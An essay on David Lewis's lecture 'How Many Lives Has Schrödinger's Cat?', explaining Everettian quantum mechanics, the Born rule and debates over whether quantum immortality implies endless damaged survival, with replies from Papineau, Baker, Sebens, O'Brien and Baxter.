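# David Lewis's "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" and the fear of quantum immortality

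## Quantum mechanics without collapse

"How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" is a lecture that the American philosopher David Lewis gave in Canberra in June 2001, published in 2004 after his death. It is about the no-collapse interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 and which is usually known as the many-worlds interpretation. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Lewis argued that anyone who accepts the view should expect to survive every danger they meet, forever, in worse and worse condition. The milder half of this claim, that a person should expect always to find themselves alive, is usually called "quantum immortality". The argument relies on a little quantum theory and an older puzzle about personal identity.

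### The cat in two states

In classical physics a particle is in one place at a time. As Butterfield (2026) explains in *The Multiverse*, a quantum state instead assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every position the particle could have, and the square of that number gives the probability of finding the particle there if someone looks. (Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, but ordinary ones will do here.) A state with non-zero amplitudes for several possibilities at once is a superposition. On the textbook reading, a particle in a superposition of "left" and "right" has no position until someone measures it, rather than having one that nobody knows. One reason for this reading is interference, in which superpositions produce statistical patterns in later measurements that a plain mixture of left-hand and right-hand particles would not produce.

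Superpositions do not stay small. The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change over time, is linear, which means that each part of a superposition develops just as it would have done alone and keeps its amplitude. Suppose a photon meets a half-silvered mirror. If it passes straight through, nothing happens. If it bounces off, it triggers a detector that breaks a bottle of poison beside a cat. A photon in a superposition of both paths must then leave the cat in a superposition too:

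√p |alive⟩ + √(1−p) |dead⟩

The brackets enclose descriptions of physical states, and the plus sign joins them into one superposition. The formula leaves out the photon, the detector and the bottle, each of which is also in two states. The squares of the two amplitudes, p and 1−p, are the weights of the two terms. With an evenly silvered mirror, p is 1/2 and each amplitude is about 0.71. With a mirror that lets through nine photons in ten, the amplitudes are about 0.95 and 0.32, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

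Erwin Schrödinger's own 1935 version used a Geiger counter, a hammer, a flask of acid and a speck of radioactive material with an even chance of one decay in an hour. He offered it as a ridiculous case. The difficulty is that people who open such boxes find a live cat or a dead one, never a blend of the two.

### Collapse, spontaneous collapse, no collapse

According to many textbooks, measurement makes the state jump. One term survives, the rest vanish, and the chance that a given term survives equals its weight. This last part is the Born rule, named after Max Born, who saw the role of probability in the theory in 1926. So the cat is found alive with probability p. The recipe works in every laboratory, but nobody has managed to say exactly what counts as a measurement or when one ends, and the measuring apparatus is made of atoms, which ought to obey the Schrödinger equation like any others.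 Some physicists have proposed that consciousness triggers the jump, but Butterfield asks why jumps triggered that way should follow the Born rule.

In 1986, Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber instead changed the equation. In their theory, known as GRW, collapse is an ordinary physical event that needs no observer. Every particle has a minute chance, at each moment, of becoming localised. At the rate they suggested, a single particle localises on average only once in some hundreds of millions of years. A cat contains so many particles that one of them localises almost at once, and because the states of all the others are tied to it, the whole cat becomes either alive or dead. The theory has two new constants, the rate of collapse and its width in space. Experiments can constrain them, because collapses that were too frequent would warm isolated objects and wash out interference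 that physicists observe. Sebens (2015), in *Killer collapse*, considers collapse rates so low that separate branches form and people live on them for a while, until a collapse destroys a branch and everyone in it. He treats our continued survival as evidence against such a universe. Lewis himself leaned towards GRW with its usual constants.

Everett proposed that the Schrödinger equation holds without exception and that both terms remain. The cat is alive on one branch and dead on another, and whoever opens the box becomes two observers, one who sees a live cat and one who sees a dead one. (The pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm also does without collapse, but it adds particles with definite positions, so it has a single outcome. In this report, "no-collapse" always means Everett's kind.) Everett added no separate law for the splitting. The cosmologist Max Tegmark (1997),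 in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, insists that Everett's one postulate is that isolated systems obey the Schrödinger equation, and that the rest has to follow from it.

A process called decoherence turns the two terms into two branches. Air molecules bounce off a standing cat in different directions than they would off a cat lying on the floor. Very soon the two terms differ in the states of a vast number of molecules, and the interference between them becomes negligible, so each evolves as if the other were not there. According to Butterfield, even dim starlight is enough to do this to a dust particle a tenth of a millimetre across, floating in outer space. Branching takes time to spread from photon to detector to bottle to cat, "like ripples on a pond", a phrase of Lewis's that Papineau (2004) repeats in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*. Decoherence does not remove either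 term, so anyone who wants only one cat at the end must add something to the theory, which Everettians decline to do.

### What the weights measure

With collapse, p is the chance that the cat lives. Without collapse, it is certain that the cat lives on some branches and dies on others, so it is no longer obvious what p is the chance of.

Counting branches gives the wrong probabilities. In Butterfield's example, ten measurements with two outcomes each yield 1,024 possible sequences, all of which occur. Counting gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, whatever the amplitudes. But if the weight of "heads" is 0.9 at each step, the Born rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 35 per cent, and experiments support the Born rule. Everettians reply that there is no definite number of branches to count, because decoherence is a matter of degree and draws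 no sharp line between branches.

So they need to interpret the weights differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the physicist Lev Vaidman calls the squared amplitude of a world its "measure of existence". Lewis's word was "intensity". A person could not feel either one. Vaidman writes that he sees the same brightness and feels the same weight however tiny his measure of existence is. The weights instead guide expectation. Under the intensity rule, one should expect outcomes in proportion to the intensities of their branches.

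Philosophers have long disputed whether Everettians are justified in using the Born rule, and Lewis was among the doubters. One attempt to justify it starts from self-locating uncertainty, which a person can have even when she knows the whole quantum state. Tegmark, following Vaidman, describes an experimenter who sleeps through a measurement while her bed is moved to one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. Each of the two women who wake up knows that both of them exist, but neither knows which room she is in. Another attempt uses decision theory. Everettians have proved that a person who knows the quantum state and whose bets satisfy certain axioms of rationality must set her odds by the Born rule.

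### One person or several

The intensity rule concerns what a person who is about to branch should expect to see. Philosophers wrote about personal division well before most of them took Everett seriously. Derek Parfit used imaginary cases, such as brain halves transplanted into two bodies and faulty teleporters, to test what people mean by survival. He held that when one person divides into two, there is no good answer to which of them is the original, and that no answer is needed. In his view, what matters in survival is that someone later carries on one's memories, character and plans, and after a division two people do.

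Vaidman applies this to himself. The Lev of 2021 has a single past, since he shares memories with just one Lev in 2020, but he corresponds to many Levs in 2030, and Vaidman considers it meaningless to ask which of them he will be. Theodore Sider reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In his view a person is, strictly, a momentary stage, and "I will be in Melbourne" is true if some suitably related later stage is in Melbourne. Someone about to divide can therefore truly say that she will be in Melbourne and also that she will be in Sydney. On either account one person has several successors, and no hidden fact makes one of them the real continuation.

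Lewis thought of people as extended through time much as roads are extended through space. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and they are two roads even where they overlap. Where Parfit sees one person who divides, Lewis saw two people who had shared all their stages up to the fork, with one body and one set of thoughts between them. One attraction for Everettians is that if two people are already present before the measurement, "Which outcome will I see?" has a different correct answer for each, although neither can know it. Simon Saunders and David Wallace argued this way in 2008. In a reply to the philosopher Paul Tappenden, they then drew back somewhat, saying that they were concerned with whether such talk is serviceable, not with what the "I" really is. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, still sees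 no need to give up Everett's simpler idea that one subject splits.

Lewis was no more worried than Parfit about a fatal branch, although his account makes it sound worse. On Parfit's account, a person facing Schrödinger's device has one successor where she might have had two, which sounds like survival. On Lewis's, two people stand in front of the device and one of them is about to die. But in a 1983 postscript to his essay "Survival and Identity", Lewis discussed a person who divides and immediately loses one of the two continuations. He reasoned that the shared stage does the wanting for both people, so the wish to survive can be a wish on behalf of the pair, and one survivor is enough to satisfy it.

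### Quantum suicide before Lewis

The idea of putting the physicist in the cat's place predates the lecture. The physicist Euan Squires described it in 1986 and the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1987. Tegmark arrived at it independently and made it well known with a preprint in 1997, published in 1998. His apparatus is a "quantum gun", which measures a particle at each pull of the trigger and either fires a bullet or only clicks, with equal weights. It does this faster than a person could notice. The gun produces a random run of bangs and clicks when it is aimed at a sandbag. The experimenter then puts her head in front of the barrel for ten more pulls. If collapse is real, she will probably hear a click or two and then nothing. Tegmark argued that without collapse, exactly one observer has experiences both before and after each pull, so she should expect with certainty to hear ten clicks. If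 she does hear them, he concluded, she may reject collapse with about 99.9 per cent confidence (1 − 0.5¹⁰). She can't convince anyone else, because her assistant sees her die on almost every branch.

Everett never published an argument for quantum immortality. Wilson (2020), in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, names the set-up the "Everett Box" in his honour but notes that he did not formulate it. Everett's biographers disagree about whether he believed in quantum immortality privately. Eugene Shikhovtsev reports that Everett was convinced his theory guaranteed him immortality, because at each branching his consciousness would follow whichever path did not lead to death. The physicist Jacques Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, repeats the claim and says Everett may have held the belief as early as 1957. Peter Byrne found that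 Everett did talk privately about playing Russian roulette for high stakes and surviving on the winning branch, but thinks it unlikely that he believed in quantum immortality, since it implies only that most of one's copies will die. That would have been a good reason for Everett to reject the view, but clever people have believed things with less support. The question remains open because there is no evidence in Everett's own writing.

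### The Canberra lecture

Lewis (1941–2001) taught at Princeton, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* ranks him among the most important philosophers of the twentieth century. Outside philosophy he is best known for holding that all possible worlds are as real as this one. Papineau warns against treating Everett's branches as worlds of this kind. The branches all belong to the one actual world, develop from its actual beginnings under its actual laws, and include far less than everything that is possible.

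Lewis visited Australia nearly every year from 1979, but not in 2000, when he had a kidney transplant. On 27 June 2001 he gave the third Jack Smart Lecture, named after the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, at the Australian National University. He had published nothing on the interpretation of quantum mechanics before. He died that October. In *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Colin Bruce (2004) reports hearing from people who had worked with Lewis that the prospect he described terrified him. This is hearsay, and Bruce also wrongly places the death "within weeks" of the lecture.

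The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* prints part of a letter of 7 April 2001 from David Lewis to Peter J. Lewis, a philosopher of physics who had written on quantum suicide the year before. In it David Lewis describes the idea behind the lecture, which he had held since "very roughly 1960", that anyone facing a branching into life and death should be confident of surviving: "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?" He traced the idea to a magazine story, which he could no longer find, about a company that claimed to transmit its passengers but really copied them and killed the originals. A 1998 draft of the lecture opens cheerfully with that company. Lewis wrote that he would take the offer if one branch of him could reach Melbourne without the seventeen-hour flight while the other died at once. The final version omits this passage. The example depends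 on a machine that kills the original instantly and delivers the copy unharmed, and few of the dangers that people actually face work that way.

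## Lewis's argument for endless, damaged survival

In the published lecture, Lewis replaced the painless copying machine with quantum branching, which does not guarantee that the survivor will be unharmed. He began with a difficulty for the no-collapse view that arises in every measurement, including harmless ones, and only later discussed the cat's situation.

### Two rules for expectation

In 1980 Lewis had named the ordinary rule for chances the Principal Principle. Under this rule, a person who believes that an event has a certain chance should be confident to that degree that it will happen. Tappenden (2023) explains in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* that Lewis was thinking of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, whose decay he took to be a matter of real chance. If a tritium atom has an even chance of decaying by a certain date, one should be 50 per cent confident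 that it will. The rule does not apply to anyone who already knows the outcome, who should go by that knowledge instead.

A physicist who believes in collapse can use this rule as it stands. The weights are chances, and chances guide expectation. An Everettian can't, because both outcomes will occur and neither has a chance of 1/2. If she is to be 50 per cent confident of seeing a live cat when she opens the box, she needs the intensity rule. (Tappenden thinks she can keep a version of the Principal Principle without the exception for people who know the outcome. Once she knows the weights, there is nothing further for her to find out.)

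In *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, Papineau reports Lewis's complaint that the intensity rule is an addition to the familiar rule for chances. Lewis observed that Everettians cannot derive one rule from the other, because a chance measures how strongly something tends to happen rather than not, while an intensity measures the size of something that happens anyway.

Papineau finds this puzzling, because Everettians don't believe in chances of the old kind and so have no use for the old rule. Like their opponents, they hold only one rule, and nobody has justified the opponents' rule either. Telling a gambler to back an outcome with a chance of 0.9 because she will probably win only repeats that the chance is high. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau calls Lewis's difficulties "insubstantial" and argues that Everett's picture makes better sense of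 probability than the orthodox one does. Even Peter J. Lewis, who used the cat's box to object to Everett, conceded that betting by weights is no more mysterious than betting by chances, as long as the gambler stays outside the box.

This is a good answer to the charge that Everettians have one rule too many, but a weaker one to the worry that intensities are the wrong sort of thing to guide expectation, which philosophers were still debating in 2026.

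### The dispute in 2026

In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that nothing could turn intensities into probabilities. They imagine a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The red fraction is 43 per cent, but this is not a probability until somebody draws a marble without regard to colour. In Everett's theory, all the branches exist and nothing corresponds to drawing a marble.

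Adlam and Barandes think Everettians can't simply add the Born rule to their physics, because the basic laws are only about the quantum state. Branches emerge from that state through decoherence, much as tables emerge from chemistry, and a chemist can't decree that all tables are yellow. Adlam and Barandes also object to adding a rule about belief instead, that a rational person matches her confidence to the squared amplitudes. This is very close to the rule that troubled Lewis. They reply that a sceptic would have no reason to obey it, and they find it odd that a principle of pure reason should refer to amplitudes, which most possible worlds do not contain. And if scientists could lay down rules of belief to suit their own theories, they would have no way of judging one theory against another.

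Adlam and Barandes are also unconvinced by the proofs from axioms of rationality. An Everettian would like to say that people should follow the axioms because they will probably do better if they do, but she has not yet justified the word "probably". On some branches, people break every axiom and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. The Everettian also can't claim that a clever bookmaker could guarantee that rule-breakers lose, since on some branches the bookmaker fails to take the bet. Finally, she could argue that the Born rule has always worked, but in Everett's theory every possible future follows every past, so past success does not show which future to expect.

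In *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2 October 2026), Baxter defends Everettian probability against them. He agrees that nobody can derive the Born rule from the Schrödinger equation, and he postulates it. His main task is to say what the probabilities are probabilities of. Some branch is certain to contain a record of a live cat, but he argues that it is still open beforehand which record will be local to a later observer, since each later observer has only one. He compares this to dealing the four aces to four players, where somebody is certain to get the ace of spades but each player has a 1/4 chance of getting it. As for the marbles, Baxter accepts that a fraction is not yet a probability, but he denies that a draw is needed to make it one, because a process that picks out one outcome could follow any probability law. Collapse theorists postulate the Born numbers, and he holds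 that Everettians may do the same.

He answers the objection about yellow tables similarly. A table's colour is a physical fact that its chemistry already settles. The quantum state likewise settles the weight of every branch, and the new postulate is only an interpretation of that weight. On induction, he distinguishes counting branches from weighing them. As the trials go on, the sequences of results that fit the Born rule can become a vanishing fraction of the total and still carry almost all of the weight. So when Adlam and Barandes say that only very rare branches obey the Born rule, they are counting branches equally, which the postulate forbids.

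The card game is an imperfect match, as Baxter admits, because four players sit at the table before the deal, whereas one person turns into all the later observers. His comparison with collapse is stronger. It leaves both Lewis and Papineau partly right, because the intensity rule is an extra postulate, but collapse theories contain one of the same kind. Everettians who accept the rule must give up Tegmark's claim that they need no postulate but the Schrödinger equation. The two sides still disagree about whether a weight can be a probability when nothing selects an outcome. Baxter says his opponents assume it can't, though they could reply that he has stipulated the opposite.

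Lewis's conclusion depends on the rule he doubted. If Adlam and Barandes are right, an Everettian has no basis for expecting one future more than another, so every prediction fails, including Lewis's prediction of misery. If Baxter is right, the probabilities concern what a person's later continuations will find. Lewis's main argument starts from the fact that a person has no continuation on a branch where she is dead.

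### What the cat should expect

Lewis granted the intensity rule for the sake of argument and asked what the cat should expect to experience. His reasoning runs as follows.

1. The intensity rule tells a person which experiences to expect.
2. There is no experience of being dead.
3. So someone who faces a branching into life and death should leave out the branches on which she has no successor, and divide her expectations among the rest in proportion to their intensities.
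4. Every cause of death leaves her a successor on some branch.
5. So she should expect to survive every danger, however many she meets.

Leaving out the fatal branches means renormalising the weights of the others. If a surviving branch has weight w, and all the surviving branches together have weight S, she should expect that branch to degree w/S. When only one branch survives, w equals S, so she should expect it to degree 1, however small its weight. In the cat's box with an evenly silvered mirror, the surviving branch has weight 0.5, and 0.5/0.5 is 1. With a mirror that lets through only one photon in a thousand, the calculation is 0.001/0.001, which is also 1.

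According to Papineau, Lewis insists throughout the lecture that the rule governs expectations of experience, but gives no further argument for this. On page 17, Lewis writes that the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all". The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes this line and suggests that one might still expect to have no further experiences. Everettians disagree about whether to leave out the fatal branches. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists Tegmark in favour, and Papineau, Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll against.

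The claim that every danger leaves a surviving successor is a claim about physics. Even if the bottle breaks, there is a branch of minute weight in which the poison molecules all drift away from the cat. Tappenden similarly holds that patients with "terminal" cancer always survive in some branch. An Everettian could resist by denying that such faint branches exist. Wallace has suggested that structures of tiny enough amplitude are a mere "trick of the light", and Adlam and Barandes quote this remark to ask where the threshold lies and what sets it. Without a threshold, whoever leaves the box alive can apply the same reasoning to her next danger and to every one after that.

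### The terrifying corollary

The cat's box is an unusual danger because the cat ends up either dead or perfectly well. Peter J. Lewis relied on this when he argued that, on Everett's view, a person invited into the box could be sure of coming out unharmed. He thought the advice to get in was absurd enough to count against the theory. But most accidents and illnesses have a third possible outcome, in which the person survives but is worse off. Leaving out the fatal branches raises the probabilities of all the remaining outcomes in proportion, and for most serious dangers injury is more likely than escaping unharmed.

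The harms also accumulate, because a person who survives one danger with damaged lungs faces the next with those same lungs. *Should we fear quantum torment?* (Aranyosi, 2012) describes Lewis as concluding that we should expect to live forever in a crippled and increasingly damaged state that barely sustains life, but disputes that this follows. Lewis also expected the survivor to be lonely. Other people's unlikely survival seldom happens on the same branches as hers, so on most branches where she lives to a fantastic age, her friends have died in the ordinary way.

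Some invented numbers illustrate how fast this happens. Suppose a danger has weight 0.5 for death, 0.4 for injured survival and 0.1 for unharmed survival. Excluding death and renormalising gives injured survival a weight of 0.8 and unharmed survival 0.2. Now suppose the same person meets such dangers repeatedly, each independent of the others, and injuries do not heal.

| Dangers met | Original weight on which she is alive | Share of that weight with no injury | Average number of injuries |
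|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 in 3,125 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | about 1 in 10 million | 8 |

An outside observer using the ordinary intensity rule should be about 99.9 per cent confident that she will be dead after ten dangers. Under Lewis's rule, she herself should expect to be alive with about eight injuries.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that injury makes people frailer, so that an injured person survives each later danger with a weight of only 0.1. Many of the injured branches then end in death too. After ten dangers, injured people still have most of the surviving weight, but about one part in 41 belongs to uninjured people, rather than one in ten million. How bad the corollary is therefore depends on how long badly damaged people can go on living.

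Papineau summarises the lecture in a footnote as saying that people should never expect death and so need not take deadly risks into account. This leaves out half of Lewis's argument, and the omission could dangerously mislead someone. In the example, a person who reckons in the ordinary way has a 40 per cent expectation of surviving one danger with injuries. On Lewis's reckoning the figure is 80 per cent, and she can't expect death to end her suffering. Danger is therefore worse if Lewis is right, and anyone who believes him has more reason than before to avoid it.

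### Wishing it false

Lewis closed by telling quantum cosmologists and enthusiasts of quantum computing to shake in their shoes. Everett's idea is elegant, he said, "but heaven forefend that it should be true!" As Papineau reports, Lewis took the prospect of endless, damaged survival as a reason to wish the theory false, which he distinguished from a reason to believe it false. His argument against the theory's truth was its trouble with probability. GRW, towards which he leaned, has real chances, so the Principal Principle applies to it directly. It also has only one outcome, so a person who dies in the box has no successor anywhere else.

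Papineau denies that Everett's theory has any such implication, but he thinks it would count against the theory if it did. People's reluctance to risk death presumably evolved because it served their ancestors' interests, and he finds it hard to believe a theory on which very different inclinations would have served those interests much better. This is a fair objection to the advice that Peter J. Lewis drew from the box example, but it has little force against the corollary, because a person who expects to survive badly injured will avoid danger at least as keenly as her ancestors did.

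Tappenden quotes Lewis's closing words but still believes in many worlds. He asks whether an eternal "terminal limbo" awaits everyone, and says people may have to find a way to cope with the prospect.

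## Should branches without a survivor be left out?

David Lewis's prediction depends on leaving out the branches where a person has no successor. If she counts those branches, the injured survivors still exist but have very little weight. Peter J. Lewis had also renormalised over only the branches with survivors in 2000, and some of the main arguments against doing so began as replies to him.

### Weighing a deadly choice

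In "What is it like to be Schrödinger's cat?", Peter J. Lewis gives the person a motive for getting into the box, since she risks a nasty but not deadly punishment if she stays out. In reasoning that Papineau quotes, he says that someone watching the cat should give each outcome 50 per cent, but that for the person in the box, the probabilities of the outcomes she survives "need to be renormalized until they sum to one". Peter J. Lewis saw no conflict between the two figures, because each is a subjective probability for a particular observer.

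Papineau replies that this assumes a particular way of making choices. A person could weigh only the outcomes that her successors will experience, or every outcome, including those where she has no successor. Suppose she values an unharmed life at 100, a life that includes the punishment at 80 and death at 0, and has an even chance of punishment if she stays out of the box. Staying out is then worth 90 by either method. Getting into the box is worth 100 if she considers only her successors, so she should get in. If she considers every outcome, getting in is worth 50, so she should stay out.

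Papineau looks for a reason to consider only successors and rejects the three he can think of. One is that only experience has value. He answers that a person can sensibly care whether her secret garden flourishes after her death, even if nobody will ever see it. Death can also count against the box without being bad in itself. In the example, death has a value of 0, and the box is still the worse choice because death takes the place of something worth 100. If outcomes without experience didn't matter, believers in collapse could ignore the risk of death too. Papineau suspects that David Lewis was thinking along these lines.

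Papineau argues that before someone gets into the box, her objective probability of survival is 50 per cent, and her confidence should match it. If she survives, she will later be certain that she has, but Papineau calls it "premature renormalization" to adopt that certainty beforehand.

The remaining reason for leaving these branches out is that a branch might exist only if it contains a conscious observer. A quantum state can be divided in many ways, and some theorists have used conscious observers to pick out the division into recognisable worlds. If they were right, there might be no branch on which she is dead. But Papineau notes that the theory would then imply no danger in an act that would probably destroy all sentient life. Most Everettians instead rely on decoherence, which happens whether or not anyone is alive.

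Papineau's replies about value and about minds are convincing. His reply about certainty is weaker, because an Everettian can't take an objective probability of 50 per cent for granted when both outcomes will happen. In his 2004 answer to David Lewis, *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, he objected instead that renormalising changes the intensity rule without a reason. That puts the burden of proof on David Lewis, who had granted a rule that covers every branch and then applied it to only some.

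### What the figure of 1 measures

Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reached a similar conclusion from a more formal starting point. Some Everettians had treated the possible outcomes of a measurement as classes of the observer's successors. For an observer in the box, those successors have a total weight of only 0.5, because she has no successors on the other branches. If her probabilities don't add up to one, a bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Baker therefore identifies outcomes with classes of branches, including those on which the observer is dead. The observer can still care about what happens on a branch where she has no successor, as people care about what happens after their death when they write a will.

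Both Lewises would restore the total in another way, by rescaling 0.5 to 1. Baxter (2026), in *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability*, explains what the rescaled number means. He assigns probabilities to physical records, such as the state of the apparatus and the room, some of which contain a living observer and some of which do not. If the surviving record has weight p, then

Pr(survival) = p

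Pr(survival, given that a successor exists) = p/p = 1

The second line is correct, but it is a conditional probability. Surgeons use the same arithmetic when they report what share of an operation's survivors have lasting damage. That figure is useful to a patient, but she can't conclude from it that she will survive.

Baxter assumes that a record is real, and has its probability, whether or not an observer is there to hold it. He admits that anyone who thinks an outcome needs someone to experience it will reject this assumption, and that his mathematics can't settle the matter. He also leaves open how the person should value the two records.

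Mallah makes the related point that the survivors' share of the remaining weight rises to 1 because the total has shrunk, while their own weight stays the same. He identifies weight with an amount of consciousness, so on his view half of the experimenter's consciousness disappears with each run of the experiment. He argues that if the amount didn't matter as long as there was some, nobody should expect to be a product of evolution, because a faint branch containing any given brain existed even shortly after the Big Bang. His argument depends on a contested theory of consciousness, but a person can accept the distinction between a share and an amount without it.

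### Can decision theory settle it?

The Everettian proofs of the Born rule concern what a rational person prefers, so they might settle how she should value death. David Wallace gives the most detailed version in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). In Baker's description of the approach, an agent plays a "quantum game", where her reward depends on the result of a measurement. She must be indifferent between two games that are physically the same process, and the only facts about a measurement that may matter to her are the system, its state and the quantity measured. Given these conditions and some standard axioms, she has to weight the rewards by the squared amplitudes. If death is one of the rewards, it gets its full weight of 0.5.

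According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a 2025 preprint by Mark William O'Brien, Wallace endorses Papineau's reply to Peter J. Lewis but admits that he has no knock-down argument against quantum immortality. He offers a short reductio: if people shouldn't expect death because they can't experience it, they shouldn't expect it in a single world either. O'Brien answers that a person who dies in a single world has no successor, whereas on Everett's view someone always carries on her memories and character. If that is what matters in survival, as Parfit held, her life has not ended but only failed to divide.

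O'Brien also thinks the proof doesn't help, because it establishes only how an agent should weigh the rewards already on her list. The believer in quantum immortality denies that oblivion belongs on that list when she is considering only her own experience. O'Brien is right about the logic, but the proof does show that anyone who ranks death alongside her other prospects, as most people do when they buy a seat belt or refuse an operation, is committed to ordinary odds.

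Other Everettians have mostly sided with Wallace. Vaidman holds that people should care about their successors' worlds in proportion to each world's measure of existence, which makes quantum suicide as bad a bet as ordinary Russian roulette. Carroll argues that the branches in which a person dies are as much in her future as the others, and that the survivors' good fortune does not compensate the versions of her who die. Tegmark later accepted that his argument does not apply to most real deaths, in which consciousness fades gradually.

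### When death comes late

Tegmark's gun has to kill faster than a person can notice. Sebens argues that if there is any delay between branching and death, the case for certain survival fails. During the delay there are several copies of the person, each effectively cut off from the others. Only one will live, and none of them knows whether she is that one. "Surely rationality does not compel you to be maximally optimistic", he writes. He thinks the argument holds even if the copies don't last long enough to have a thought, because the survivor can work out afterwards how confident she ought to have been.

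Death normally comes after the branches have separated. Sebens cites an estimate that decoherence takes 10⁻²³ seconds, at the slow end, for a gram of matter at room temperature in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, while poison takes minutes to kill. Mallah uses a similar example, in which the gun's victims bleed to death slowly. While they are dying, it is obvious that the experiment was a bad idea. The survivors end up exactly as they would have if the others had died at once, so he concludes that a quicker death doesn't make the experiment any better.

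Baker disputes part of this, arguing that uncertainty after branching can't be the basis of probability in these cases, since anyone alive to wonder about the result can infer that she is not on the fatal branch. He admits that a person might live briefly on that branch, so he designs an experiment without the delay, in which the observer is dead but revivable before the branching and life-support equipment revives her on only one branch. Sebens's argument doesn't apply to that experiment, though it does apply to almost everything that actually kills people.

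Renormalising has a further problem when death is delayed, because the result depends on when the person checks for successors. Take the box with an evenly silvered mirror, and suppose that if the bottle breaks, she survives the poison, badly injured, on one millionth of the weight of that branch. If she compares the start of the hour with the end, the unharmed branch has weight 0.5 and the injured one 0.0000005, so she should expect to be unharmed to degree 0.999999. But just after the photon meets the mirror, she has living successors on both branches, so she leaves neither out and should expect each to degree 0.5. On the branch with the broken bottle, she can afterwards leave out her deaths and expect injured survival to degree 1, which makes her overall expectation of ending the hour injured 0.5.

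| Outcome | Original weight | Renormalised once, at the end | Renormalised at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmed | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| Injured | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Dead | 0.4999995 | left out | left out |

Someone who renormalises once is nearly certain, as she climbs into the box, that she will be fine. A moment after the mirror, having learned nothing, she ought to be only 50 per cent confident that the bottle is whole. A rule for expectation should not make her change her mind without new information. Renormalising at each stage avoids this, but it removes Peter J. Lewis's reason for getting into the box. It also makes David Lewis's corollary worse, since she now expects a 50 per cent chance of being poisoned and living through it. So the delay is a good argument against the optimistic version of quantum immortality, but it is not enough to refute the pessimistic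 one, because David Lewis held that even the unlucky copy has a successor somewhere.

### O'Brien's two questions

O'Brien's own defence of quantum immortality starts from an ambiguity in "What should I expect?" This can mean "What will happen?", and he agrees that the Born rule answers that question, even when it concerns the death of the person asking. It can also mean "Where shall I find myself?" He takes this to be about what the person's successors will experience, given that she has some, so branches without successors are irrelevant to it. His analogy is someone who asks what sort of home she could provide if she had a child. Her income in the futures where she stays childless doesn't affect the answer.

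Papineau complains that David Lewis altered the intensity rule for no reason, but on O'Brien's reading, Lewis applied the rule to a narrower question. O'Brien and Baxter agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a person may reasonably live by the answer to that narrower question.

O'Brien says that anyone who calls this irrational must add one of two assumptions. The first is an axiom about value, that a rational person must care about every branch and not only those she will experience. The second is a further fact about identity, that a particular person was on the fatal branch or the surviving branch all along, which gives her something to be uncertain about before the gun fires. This second option is David Lewis's own account of persons. O'Brien thinks both are awkward for Everettians such as Carroll and Wallace, who like the theory because it needs so little besides the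 quantum state.

Baxter's model provides a third option. He postulates that the weights of physical records are objective probabilities, so the person has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and this requires no hidden fact about who she is. An Everettian who wants no postulates will dislike this too, but already needs something like it to make sense of ordinary experiments.

The comparison with a child also counts against O'Brien. A woman can know what home she could offer a child without knowing whether she will have one, or whether she should. Similarly, a person can know what her successors would find, if she has any, without knowing whether to get into the box. To decide, she has to compare having successors on many branches with having them on few, and the narrower question leaves out this comparison. O'Brien can reply that the person might not care about the difference, and perhaps some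 people don't. But a person who does care can act on her preference without a new axiom. She would need one only to claim that people who don't care are irrational.

O'Brien accepts that the argument may end in a stalemate, and tries to break it with a story. Future physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors ought to trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everyone without warning. By their theory, this should happen within five minutes, yet the reactors have run for over twenty years. People conclude that Everett was right and that they are constantly being destroyed on other branches. O'Brien predicts that they would stop being afraid and come to expect survival. He takes this as a reason to prefer that attitude, since it is the one people could live with.

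The prediction is plausible as psychology, but the story follows only the survivors. A study of Russian roulette that interviewed only survivors would also find that the players were relaxed. O'Brien anticipates this objection and replies that if there is no fact about what to expect, the survivors can't be mistaken. By then he is defending an attitude that a person may adopt, whereas David Lewis claimed that everyone who accepts the no-collapse view should expect to survive. None of O'Brien's arguments supports that stronger claim, and without it, believing Everett doesn't commit anyone to sharing Lewis's fear.

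### Survival as evidence

David Lewis also wrote that someone who repeatedly exposed herself to a deadly danger and found herself still alive would have "excellent evidence" that there is no collapse (p. 19 of the lecture, quoted in *Expecting Immortality*). Tegmark had made the same claim about surviving his experiment with a gun.

The argument depends on how the survivor describes what she has learned. Suppose she hears ten clicks in a row. If collapse is real, the chance of this was 1 in 1,024. If her evidence is "someone with my memories survived", it was certain on the no-collapse view, and it favours that view by 1,024 to 1. Papineau says her evidence is more specific than that. She has learned that *she* is the survivor, and he holds that this was no more likely without collapse than with it, so it does not change the odds between the theories.

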